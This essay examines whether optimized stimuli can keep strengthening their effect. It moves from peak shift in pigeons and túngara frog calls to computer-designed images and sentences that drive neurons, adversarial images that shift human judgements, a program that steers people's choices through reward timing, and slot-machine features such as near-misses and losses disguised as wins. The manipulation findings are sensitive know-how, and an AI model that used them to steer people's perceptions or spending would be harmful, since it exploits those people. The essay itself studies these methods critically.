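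*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* sets out the usual explanation as it applies to pigeons. Reward creates a hill of attraction around the rewarded colour, and training without reward creates a hill of avoidance around the unrewarded one. The numbers below are invented for a case where both hills have the same width, the unrewarded colour's wavelength is 10 nanometres (nm) longer than the rewarded colour's, and avoidance is half as strong as attraction.

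| Distance from rewarded colour (nm) | −20 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 14 | 61 | 88 | 100 | 88 | 61 |
| Avoidance | 1 | 7 | 16 | 30 | 44 | 50 |
| Attraction minus avoidance | 13 | 54 | 72 | 70 | 44 | 11 |

A colour 5 nm beyond the rewarded one draws a slightly stronger response than the rewarded colour, because it loses a little attraction but a lot of avoidance. The response peaks at 74, about 3 nm beyond the rewarded colour. It then falls, and at 20 nm it has almost gone. Subtraction alone therefore gives a small gain with a clear maximum. Real pigeons also tend to peck faster overall after this kind of training, an effect called behavioural contrast, which subtraction does not explain.

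Peak shift can be weaker than this, or absent. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees visited a new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one, but no more often. With unrewarded stimuli on both sides, the effects of avoidance should cancel out and the peak should stay where it was. *When time matters* cites an experiment on people that found no shift in that situation.

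### Rearranging a signal or making it stronger

The fritillaries' response kept rising across the whole range they could see, while the pigeons' peaked close to the familiar colour. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, offer an explanation for this kind of difference. They reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people, and found two main shapes of response curve.

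Changing the colour of a light mostly shifts stimulation from some receptor cells in the eye to others, while the total stays constant. The animal's response then peaks near the familiar stimulus, at a level not much higher than the familiar stimulus itself produces. Making a light brighter or a sound louder increases the total stimulation, and the response often keeps rising, so that some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. The pattern was much the same for learned and inherited responses, and Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

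Their model in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* suggests why. For example, an eye might have two receptor cells, each with an activity between 0 and 1, and a familiar object might produce activities of 0.6 and 0.2. The model predicts the response to a new object by multiplying each cell's activity for the new object by its activity for the familiar one, then adding the results.

- The familiar object scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40.
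- Swapping the two activities gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24.
- Making both activities half as strong again gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.60.

The stronger object scores higher than the original even though it is a less exact match. But the model's maximum score is 0.80, reached when both cells are fully active. The scores only rank the objects, so a score of 0.80 does not necessarily mean twice as much pecking or chasing as 0.40.

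Animals sometimes respond more to a weaker signal, depending on what they have learned to ignore. In one experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist describe, some rats learned to respond to a rewarded noise of 87 decibels and ignore an unrewarded one of 78, while others learned the reverse. The first group responded more as the noise got louder, and the second responded more as it got quieter. Male grayling butterflies similarly chased darker dummies more than lighter ones.

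Size can work like intensity. Kosaki and Pearce (2015), in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, trained rats to escape from a pool by finding a platform beside a black panel. Rats trained with a 50 cm wide panel then spent more time near a new 100 cm panel than near the familiar one, while rats trained with the 100 cm panel had no clear preference. The experiment tested only one increase in size, so it doesn't show where the preference would stop. The preference may not continue at larger sizes, since chicks lost interest in Ross-Smith's rods when they were thicker than about 4.5 mm.

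### Weber's law and the frog's extra chuck

Even a response that keeps rising may rise more and more slowly. Male túngara frogs attract females with a long whine followed by one or more short "chucks". In experiments in Panama published in 2011, Akre, Ryan and colleagues found that females prefer calls with more chucks, but this preference depends on the ratio between the numbers of chucks in the calls they compare.

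This is an example of Weber's law, under which the perceived difference between two quantities depends on their proportion rather than the absolute difference. UT Austin News' *Females Can Place Limits on Evolution of Attractive Features in Males* illustrates it with oranges. Anyone can see at a glance that six oranges are more than five, but hardly anyone could tell 101 from 100.

A male who gives two chucks against a rival's one has a ratio of 2. If he gives six against five, he still leads by one chuck, but the ratio is only 1.2. He would need ten chucks to bring it back to 2. If each doubling adds the same amount of appeal, the sixth chuck adds about 26 percent as much as the second did, and the eleventh about 14 percent. This is the same log-linear curve as in the charity example.

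Bats that eat the frogs compare calls in the same way, so each extra chuck also adds less danger than the last. The researchers therefore concluded that female perception, not predation, limits how elaborate the calls become.

Intensity gradients can keep rising without contradicting Weber's law, because researchers usually measure intensity on a logarithmic scale. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in power, so a response that rises by an equal amount with each 10-decibel step is log-linear too. The rats' two noises differed by only 9 decibels, but the louder one had about eight times the power.

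An optimizer facing such poor returns could try a different kind of signal instead of adding more of the same. In *Research team finds species share perceptual capabilities that affect how communication evolves* (2011), Farris, one of the frog researchers, suggests that Weber's law may lead evolution to do the same by favouring new kinds of signal. There may be many unused preferences. Ross-Smith cites experiments in which females of a related frog species preferred calls with an added chuck, although males of their species never make one. A flat curve for one feature is therefore weak evidence that the whole signal has reached its limit.

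Exaggeration has another drawback when the target can resist. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes begging calls that sound like a whole brood, and the warblers work harder to feed it. In 2001 Holen and colleagues modelled this kind of manipulation and found that the parasite has to keep its signal below a threshold, above which hosts could use the exaggeration to recognize the intruder.

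### From chicks to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues that supernormal stimuli govern people as powerfully as they govern other animals. In *Waistland* (2007) and *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), she describes junk food as an exaggerated version of the sugar, salt and fat our ancestors craved, and television as an exaggerated version of laughter, smiling faces and sudden action. Slot-machine lights and sounds would also fit this pattern.

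Some evidence from humans is consistent with the animal experiments. Costa and Corazza compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs and found that the eyes and lips were larger and rounder in the portraits. In an experiment that Kosaki and Pearce cite, volunteers who had learned that a tone signalled an electric shock had a stronger skin response to louder test tones.

But Barrett's examples are mostly analogies, without measurements of how people's responses change as the exaggeration increases. People may eat junk food because it is cheap, convenient and heavily advertised, as well as because it exaggerates a natural taste. It is also too easy to call something supernormal after it has become popular. The idea would be more useful if it predicted how much exaggeration people will respond to. There is clearly a limit in some cases, since enough sugar will make any drink unpleasant.

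Writers on art have used peak shift to explain why a caricature can seem more like a person than a photograph does. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* compares this to a rat that learns to pick a rectangle over a square and then prefers an even longer rectangle. People, however, can work out a rule such as "choose the longer one" and apply it deliberately, so a person who picks the longest rectangle may not be more strongly attracted to it. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift emerges when something hinders the use of rules.

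The gull experiments also differ from human life in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. Ross-Smith's incubator chicks were less than two days old, had no experience of real bills, and saw each model for half a minute. Their response was a single, nearly automatic act. A human adult looking at an advertisement has seen thousands of others, can recall being disappointed by some of them, and must take several steps before buying anything. Even gull chicks quickly adjust their pecking as they gain experience.

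The findings about perception should carry over best to humans. Weber's law describes human judgements too, and our eyes and ears also have limits on the rates and intensities they can register. A brighter screen or a louder sound should therefore bring diminishing returns, and eventually discomfort. It is much less clear how these findings apply to language. Rewording an argument seems more like rearranging a signal, while adding arguments seems more like intensifying it. If that comparison holds, improving the wording should reach its limit sooner than adding arguments, but we can't determine from the animal experiments whether it does.

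## Images and sentences designed by computer to drive the brain

Tinbergen and Ross-Smith chose by hand which features of a gull's bill to exaggerate. Neuroscientists can now leave that choice to a computer. They first record how a brain area responds to many ordinary images or sentences, and fit a model that predicts the response to any new one. A program then searches for the input with the highest predicted response. The researchers show that input to an animal or a person and measure the actual response.

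One way to search is to score a large stock of existing inputs and keep the best, as in best-of-n selection. If the model is an artificial neural network, a program can also use gradient search, which calculates how a tiny change to each part of the input would alter the score, makes all the helpful changes at once, and repeats this thousands of times. Gradient search gets much further than random changes would, because a colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers.

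### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) applied the method to V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, in monkeys. Their synthetic images pushed the activity of chosen V4 sites above the levels that occur naturally, so the range of things a monkey normally sees doesn't set the limit on how strongly these neurons can respond.

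Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, attempted a harder task in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the same pathway. They looked for slight changes to ordinary photographs that would raise the activity of one site without affecting its neighbours. On the first day, monkeys saw at least 10,000 photographs while implanted electrodes recorded their neurons. Overnight, the researchers fitted a network to about ten recording sites and used it to alter 50 new photographs. The next day, the monkeys saw the original and altered versions of each, typically 40 times.

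In one experiment, three sites responded as follows, in spikes (nerve impulses) per second.

| Target site | Range over 50 ordinary photographs | Average over the altered versions | Altered average against the best ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 75% higher |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 13% higher |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 7% lower |

The best of 10,000 photographs would presumably beat the best of these 50, so the altered photographs' leads over ordinary ones are smaller than they look. But the table compares an average altered photograph with the best ordinary one, which makes the leads look smaller. Later experiments targeted combinations of several sites, and the typical gain was 2.7 standard deviations. A site's whole natural range is about 4 standard deviations.

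More searching with the same network would probably not have helped much. The search had already taken about 5,000 steps per image towards a target far out of reach, and the network generally predicted larger gains than the monkeys showed. This shortfall came at least partly from errors in the model. When the researchers replaced the monkey with a simulated one, built from the same network, and fitted the model with far more data, the ratio of intended to unintended changes was still five times lower than predicted. As with the imperfect predictor in the search for the best message, images designed with a more accurate model might drive the neurons further, and nobody has found the upper limit of their response.

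The method also requires a different alteration for each photograph. When the researchers looked for a single pattern that could be laid over any photograph, the network predicted no net effect. Anyone using the method on a person would therefore have to know what the person was about to see, which is easy on a screen and much harder elsewhere.

### Sentences that make the language network work hardest

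In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on the language network, a set of regions in the left half of the brain that respond to speech and text. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The researchers then fitted a model to predict the average response to a sentence from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early language model.

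Researchers used a model of the brain's response to score about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, then picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. Three new people read these along with the 1,000 sentences used to build the model. The high-scoring sentences drew a response 85.7 percent above the average for the original sentences, and the low-scoring ones drew a response 97.5 percent below it. When four more people read the sentences in blocks of one kind at a time, the high-scoring sentences still drew the strongest response and the low-scoring ones the weakest, but the high-scoring sentences were only 12.9 percent above the originals. These percentages depend heavily on the size of the baseline response, so they are not a good guide to how much a sentence can increase the brain's response.

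The comparison was also with an average sentence, not the best one. All of the high-scoring sentences came from existing text, so the experiment shows that a program can find sentences that evoke unusually strong responses, but not that it can surpass natural language. In a smaller test that came closer to that question, Tuckute and colleagues used gradient search to rewrite random sentences. The rewritten sentences raised the response by 57 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the sentences found by searching, but the difference may mean little because the first figure comes from two readers and the second from three. Attempts to lower the response by rewriting failed, probably because the rewriting often produced something like a list of words, which the model had never learned to score.

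The sentences that drew strong responses were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", while those that drew weak responses included "We were sitting on the couch." Surprising sentences generally drew stronger responses, but responses were highest for sentences that raters placed in the middle of the scale for grammar and plausibility, and lower for both gibberish and plain, sensible statements. A program that kept making its sentences stranger would therefore eventually get weaker responses. The charity example showed the same rise and fall.

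The researchers think that once a string of words is enough like language, the network's activity depends on how hard the string is to process. Exciting sentences drew no more activity than their surprisingness would explain, and cheerful ones drew slightly less. A sentence that drives the network mainly by being hard to read would be of little use to an advertiser.

### Altered photographs and human judgement

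The most radical theoretical argument against a limit is based on adversarial images, whose effects can be tested on people's behaviour instead of their brain activity. For years, researchers disagreed about whether people respond to these images at all. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found weak agreement between people and networks, and this agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour.

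In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. They had altered one copy so that neural networks would be more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other so that networks would be more likely to classify it as a truck. With no time limit, people chose which copy was more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Guessing would not help, because the omelette itself gave no clue and anyone who always picked the more distorted copy would get one of the two questions wrong.

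People chose the copy that the networks favoured 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent by guessing, when pixel brightness changed by at most 2 steps on a 255-step scale. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The effect on people grew as the limit rose from 2 to 16 steps, but it stayed modest: they chose the favoured copy roughly 56 percent of the time on average across the four limits. Even at 16 steps, people made few mistakes when asked directly what a picture showed.

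*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported a much larger effect the same year. The study guided its search with networks that had been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to label altered images correctly. Such networks resist many of the alterations that work only on machines, so the alterations that still change their labels are more likely to affect people too. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, 119 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals.

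The researchers measured the size of each alteration by squaring the change in every number in the image, adding the squares and taking the square root. On this scale, two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognizing an object. But with a designed alteration of size 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alteration was designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect on people, and so did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal.

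Veerabadran's largest alterations were not much smaller, since changing every number in a picture of this size by 16 steps gives about 24 on the same scale. So the difference in results probably comes less from the size of the alterations than from the network that guided them and the freedom to concentrate them in one part of the picture. This is the clearest case so far of a response that looked nearly flat because of the optimization method, as anyone who had tested only ordinary networks would have concluded that human vision was immune.

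Moderate adversarial training produced more effective images than light training, but images from heavy training disrupted people's judgements less for alterations of the same size. Larger alterations had larger effects throughout the tested range, though people generally needed about twice as much alteration as a network of the same kind to be equally disrupted. Varying how long the pictures were shown, from a tenth of a second to nearly a second, made little difference.

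None of these images outdid nature the way the striped rod outdid the gull's head. An ordinary photograph of a cat gets people to answer "cat" more reliably than the altered pictures did. But the program changed people's answers with much less alteration than anyone had thought necessary. It may have done so by faintly drawing a real cat, in which case "cat" is a reasonable answer rather than a malfunction of the viewer's brain.

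More recent work looks at differences between viewers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images near the border between two of a network's categories, where people might disagree. It reports that limited behavioural data was enough to match the networks to those differences. In principle, a program could then tailor an ambiguous picture to a particular viewer.

### Rewards that steer choices

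An experiment on decisions comes a little closer to ordinary manipulation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It was designed to make people favour one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not simply assign more to that square.

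The researchers first trained a network to imitate 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network by trial and error and tested it on 157 new people. These participants chose the target square 70 percent of the time, although equal rewards might suggest an even split.

The program did this by tending to place rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. Against a simple simulated learner, it offered a few early rewards for the target and none for the alternative, then used up the alternative's rewards late in the game, when the learner was mostly choosing the target. The same approach worked in a test of withholding a response and in a social exchange game, where one version of the program steered people towards a fair outcome.

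The imitation network chose the target 76.4 percent of the time, so the adversary again did better against the model than against people. Further optimization might have added little under these rules. Against a standard learning algorithm, the adversary reached 73.4 percent, about the same as an earlier reward schedule whose designers knew exactly which algorithm they faced. Two quite different methods may have reached the same limit, set largely by the requirement to give both squares equal rewards. If so, the limit comes from the channel and could disappear under looser rules.

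An even split is a weak baseline, because a person with some knowledge of psychology could also design a misleading schedule. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set up a competition in which teams designed reward schedules using either mathematical models of choice or psychological principles. The results appeared in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, the models steered choices more effectively than intuition or traditional psychology did. So optimization adds something to what a skilled human would do, at least when people are choosing between two squares and little is at stake.

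### From a firing rate to a belief

A strong response in the brain does not necessarily change what someone sees or does. The altered photographs in the 2025 monkey experiments were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, even though they drove some neurons past their natural range. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to much the same perception. They did not test whether the alterations affected what the monkeys perceived, and they controlled about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons.

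The picture experiments measured judgements that people have no reason to defend, such as whether an omelette looks slightly more like a cat. Someone who hears an argument about immigration, by contrast, has existing opinions, can ask who is speaking and why, and may discuss it with a friend the next day. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that altering a picture could make a politician's face look more trustworthy, but they tested only categories of objects and animals.

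Attention over an hour is different again, because it depends on how people respond to the hundredth stimulus as well as the first. The monkey experiments mixed altered and ordinary images at random to prevent adaptation. That makes sense for measuring neurons, but it removes the habituation that made Tinbergen's best model lose its lead. Tuckute's readers saw each sentence only once, so that they would stay engaged.

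Data on neurons is also far easier to collect than data on beliefs. At five images a second, 20,000 presentations take about 67 minutes, and the researchers can fit a new model to the same animal overnight. Twenty thousand ten-minute conversations with one person would take 139 days without a break, and the person's opinions would change along the way. A persuader therefore has to pool data from many people and hope that a new listener resembles them. Pooling worked for the language network, where a model fitted to five people predicted the responses of others, but people probably differ more in what they believe than in how hard they find a sentence to read.

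## Slot machines: laboratory tests and gambling records

The program that steered people towards one of two squares did so by controlling when each square gave a reward, and its players had little to lose. Slot machines also control when people win, but players bet their own money, and companies have been refining the machines for decades. Researchers have tested many of the machines' features in the laboratory, and governments have counted the machines, the money and the people harmed.

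In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes how the gambling industry designs its games, seating and casino floors to maximize "time on device". Most of the gambling addicts Schüll interviewed played to reach "the zone", a trance in which they lost track of time and money, and had no illusions about winning big. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a lawyer in a California trial accused Meta and Google of designing their apps to behave like "digital casinos".

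### How a bet becomes an outcome

A modern slot machine contains a random number generator, which runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. When someone places a bet, the machine converts the current value into positions for the reels, as Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*. The result doesn't depend on how the reels spin or on what happened in earlier games.

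The conversion uses a hidden list of positions called a virtual reel, which designers can weight. Suppose each visible reel has 20 symbols, one of them the jackpot. A player would expect the jackpot symbol to stop on the payline, the row that counts, once in 20 spins. But the virtual reel might have 100 positions, of which one leads to the jackpot symbol and 10 lead to each of its two neighbours. The jackpot symbol then stops on the payline in 1 percent of spins and just above or below it in 20 percent. With three such reels, the jackpot comes up once in a million spins, while a player judging by the visible reels would expect it once in 8,000.

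Those numbers are invented, but some real machines produce near-misses much more often than chance would. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), a review of 51 studies, cites manufacturers' design documents that show this.

Most video machines also let people bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of someone who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays the sounds and animations of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

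Betting on more lines makes these celebrations much more frequent, and most of them are for disguised losses. Betting this way does not change the payout percentage, the share of all bets that the machine returns in the long run. The share it keeps is called the house edge.

### What an hour of play costs

The average cost of playing depends on three numbers:

expected loss per hour = stake per spin × spins per hour × house edge

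A game can take as little as three or four seconds. A player who bets £1 every 4 seconds makes 900 bets an hour, so with a house edge of 8 percent, the expected loss is £1 × 900 × 0.08 = £72 an hour. The table shows the expected hourly loss for other settings and how long £100 would last on average. Luck makes individual sessions much longer or shorter.

| Stake | Seconds per spin | House edge | Loss per hour | Time until £100 is gone |
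|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 4 | 8% | £72 | 1 h 23 min |
| £1 | 8 | 8% | £36 | 2 h 47 min |
| £1 | 4 | 4% | £36 | 2 h 47 min |
| £0.20 | 4 | 8% | £14.40 | 6 h 57 min |
| £5 | 2.5 | 8% | £576 | 10 min |

Someone who plays until the money runs out loses £100 in every row. A better design can make the money last longer or bring the player back sooner, but the player can't lose more than they have or can borrow. This limit doesn't depend on how attractive the machine is, so spending per player could stop rising even while the machine became more attractive. The extra appeal would then show up only as longer sessions, more frequent visits or more debt.

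Play is typically much cheaper than in most of these examples. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), the average online slots session in Britain from January to March 2026 lasted 15 minutes, with 124 spins and a loss of £3.82. That is about £15 an hour, or 3 pence a spin. On machines in betting shops, the average loss was £12.48 over 132 spins, about three times as much per spin.

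### Losses disguised as wins

*Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of arousal, while 40 novices played. Disguised losses produced as large a response as real wins, and ordinary losses produced a smaller one.

Disguised losses also distort players' memory of how they did. In a later experiment by Dixon's team, reported in Pacific Standard's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines*, players won 28 times on average but guessed that they had won 33 times with the sound off and 36 times with it on. Multi-line play without sound therefore came with about 5 imagined wins, and sound added another 3. This combined effect was only on what players remembered. The vast majority preferred the session with sound, but that preference doesn't show how much longer they would have played.

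In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015) assigned 157 people to one of three sound conditions and found that negative sounds made disguised losses easier to recognize. People usually pause longer before the next spin after a win, so Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) measured these pauses in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*. With negative sounds, pauses after disguised losses were more like those after ordinary losses.

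People seem to choose games and bets that produce disguised losses. Barton and colleagues report that problem gamblers prefer such games more than other players do. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* notes that players tend to bet on the maximum number of lines, which gives them more disguised losses than real wins. In one study of 83 people, fewer than 6 percent of spins were on a single line. The players may have had other reasons for betting on several lines, such as not wanting to miss a win on a line they had left out.

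### Near-misses

The psychologist B.F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost winning makes people more likely to keep playing, at no cost to the machine's owner. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) tested this with a simple two-reel game. In a sixth of spins, a chosen symbol stopped on the payline and the player won 50 pence. In a third, it stopped one position away, which was a near-miss.

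Forty volunteers found near-misses less pleasant than complete misses, but near-misses gave them a stronger desire to keep playing. Their desire increased only when they had picked the symbol themselves, and mostly on spins in which the symbol passed through the payline and stopped just beyond it. In brain scans of another 15 people, near-misses activated some of the same areas as wins.

Kassinove and Schare ran the best-known experiment on how long people keep playing, which Clark and colleagues didn't measure. Different groups got near-misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins. The researchers then removed all wins and near-misses and let people play for as long as they liked. The 15, 30 and 45 percent groups made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 further spins, respectively.

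The results rise and then fall, with a peak at about 30 percent, but the best and worst groups differed by only 4.4 spins, or about 15 seconds at the pace of a casino machine. Pisklak and colleagues also point out that individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.5 spins in the 30 percent group, so a few very persistent people could have produced the peak. Papers on gambling still cite the result as a curve that rises and then falls, with a best dose of about 30 percent.

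Other researchers had trouble reproducing this result. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, and near-miss frequency affected persistence in only one, where the most effective rate was 66 percent. MacLin and colleagues found that people played most at a rate of 45 percent, but the differences could have been due to chance. Sundali and colleagues analyzed records from 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino and found no sign that near-misses led them to play longer or place more bets.

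An experiment by Côté and colleagues got a clearer result. After the wins stopped, people who still saw near-misses played for longer than people who didn't. But in the first part of the experiment, every win had followed a near-miss, and a near-miss was followed by a win 75 percent of the time. The players therefore had good reason to continue after a near-miss, unlike players on a real machine, where a near-miss doesn't change the chance of winning on the next spin.

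Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests with 296 students. Wins secretly stopped after the first 300 spins, and 178 students played beyond that point. Some of them now saw a near-miss wherever a win would have been, and others saw a loss that looked less like a win. The two groups did not differ reliably in how long they kept playing. Two experiments with eight pigeons each were also inconclusive.

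Their last experiment makes these failures less informative. Pigeons learned to respond to a signal that food was coming, but the signal didn't make them keep pecking for longer once the food stopped. Counting responses after the wins stop may therefore be a poor way to detect what keeps a gambler playing, which would weaken the positive results as well as the negative ones.

Queensland has banned the deliberate design of near-misses, and Barton and colleagues consider the ban justified. Experiments have not reliably shown that near-misses prolong play, so the ban is easier to defend on the grounds that they excite people and misrepresent their chances of winning.

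Researchers have mostly studied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much combining them adds. Ross-Smith's gull chicks responded more strongly with each added feature at first, but then their response leveled off. Gamblers' responses may level off too, but testing this would require an experiment that varies several features together and lets people play as long as they want.

### More machines, more problem gamblers

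A laboratory session lasts an hour at most, while gambling problems develop over months or years. Population records cover those longer periods, but they are better evidence of how many machines people can reach than of how well the machines are designed.

The exposure hypothesis predicts that more machines will cause more harm, while the adaptation hypothesis predicts that harm will level off or fall as people adjust. Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues (2022) list possible reasons for adaptation: the novelty wears off, people learn from each other, bad consequences mount up, and governments introduce prevention and treatment.

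In *Access or adaptation?* (2009), Storer, Abbott and Stubbs tested both hypotheses with 34 surveys from Australia and New Zealand, leaving out two whose results looked anomalous or didn't fit the data. Each additional machine was associated with about 0.8 more problem gamblers (95 percent interval 0.6 to 1.0).

They also looked for a curve that flattened as machines became more common. Their best estimate put the peak at one machine for every ten people, far beyond the density of any place in the data, and the bend in the curve could easily have been chance. They therefore found no sign of a ceiling within the range they observed, but as with the charity's first thousand drafts, this is little evidence of what would happen beyond it.

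But the surveys also supported part of the adaptation hypothesis. When the density of machines stayed the same, the share of adults with a gambling problem fell by about 0.09 percentage points a year. Adding one machine per 1,000 adults would raise the share by about 0.08 points, so a country that did this every year would see almost no change. Its government might conclude that gambling harm had reached a natural limit, even though each new machine still added as much harm as the last.

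Something like this may have happened in New Zealand, where Abbott found that estimates of problem gambling fell over nine years while total losses rose substantially.

The decline over time may partly reflect harm. Storer and colleagues suggest that some people may stop being problem gamblers because they have run out of money, gone to prison or killed themselves. If so, the number of current problem gamblers could hold steady or fall while the number of people harmed kept growing.

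These results could also overstate the harm machines cause if companies install them where people already gamble heavily. The surveys are imprecise too. If 1.5 percent of people have a gambling problem, a survey of 2,000 has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. But Vasiliadis, Jackson and colleagues (2013) cite other studies, from several countries, that associate access to machines with higher spending, longer play and more problem gambling.

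### Who loses the money

Gambling losses are concentrated among a small share of customers. In a British parliamentary debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), an MP cited a House of Lords committee's finding that 60 percent of the industry's profits come from the 5 percent of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk. On those figures, the average customer in that group generates about 28 times as much profit as the average other customer. The figures cover all gambling, and the share for slots alone could be different. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up report, *Gambling Harm* (2026), again describes the industry as "particularly reliant" on a small proportion of higher-spending customers.

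As with the video app, totals can therefore hide what happens to the heaviest users. If a new design made the top 5 percent lose 10 percent more and everyone else lose 10 percent less, total losses would rise by 2 percent. A company optimizing for revenue would keep that design, even though 95 percent of its customers lost less.

The heaviest players are also the most likely to run out of money. A July 2026 letter from the Gambling Commission, summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026), links high spending with a much greater likelihood of debt problems. A lack of money may therefore stop these players before any psychological limit does.

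### Norway removes its machines

Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006 and banned the machines on 1 July 2007. There were no legal machines for about a year and a half, until the state monopoly introduced about a fifth as many as before. According to the Nordic Welfare Centre, the new machines required a personal card, limited how much each person could lose, did not pay out in cash and had less stimulating lights and sounds.

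In *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009), Lund followed 1,293 former machine players from before the ban to after it. They gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems once the machines were gone. Gambling revenue and calls to the national helpline also fell. Gambling on foreign websites increased, but by much less than machine gambling had fallen. Much of the demand therefore seems to have depended on the machines themselves and how easy they were to reach, since people with a fixed appetite for gambling would have replaced more of their machine play with other gambling.

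By contrast, SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits* reports no significant change in problem gambling between two surveys of the general population, one before the ban and one after it. The surveys could easily have missed a fall of a third if they were about as precise as typical Australian ones, so this result does not necessarily contradict Lund's. Lund's method was more sensitive because it followed the same people, but it had no comparison group, and some machine players would have cut down even without the ban.

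The ban may also have changed who developed serious problems. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) compared 99 people who sought treatment before or after the ban, and found that the later group was younger and better educated. The ban reduced gambling overall, but some people were still vulnerable to other forms of gambling.

### Britain slows the games and caps the stakes

In October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission required each online slot spin to last at least 2.5 seconds and banned several features, including celebrations of losses disguised as wins. Its *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) found that people played less intensely afterwards and did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower spins. Several other measures of play did not change. Because the rules took effect together, the assessment can't separate the effect of slower spins from the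 effects of banning the other features.

Rules in force since January 2025 extend the bans on quick spins and false celebrations to other online casino games, according to the law firm Wiggin. From 9 April 2025, nobody could bet more than £5 per spin on online slots, and from 21 May the limit for people aged 18 to 24 was £2.

Gambling Commission figures allow a comparison between the first three months of 2026 and the same months of 2025, just before the limits began.

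| Online slots, January to March | 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses by players | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Active accounts per month | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Average loss per session | £3.82 | −5% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |

Players lost more in total despite the limits. Dividing the totals shows that the increase came from 6 percent more accounts, about 1 percent more spins per account, and nearly 5 percent more lost per spin. The drop in long sessions is harder to interpret because some operators changed how they measure a session.

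Losses on slots also rose from October to December 2025, by 10 percent to a record £788 million, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reports that online casino revenue rose 14.8 percent to £5.7 billion over the whole financial year, while online betting revenue fell 6.6 percent. Some people may have moved from sports betting to casino games.

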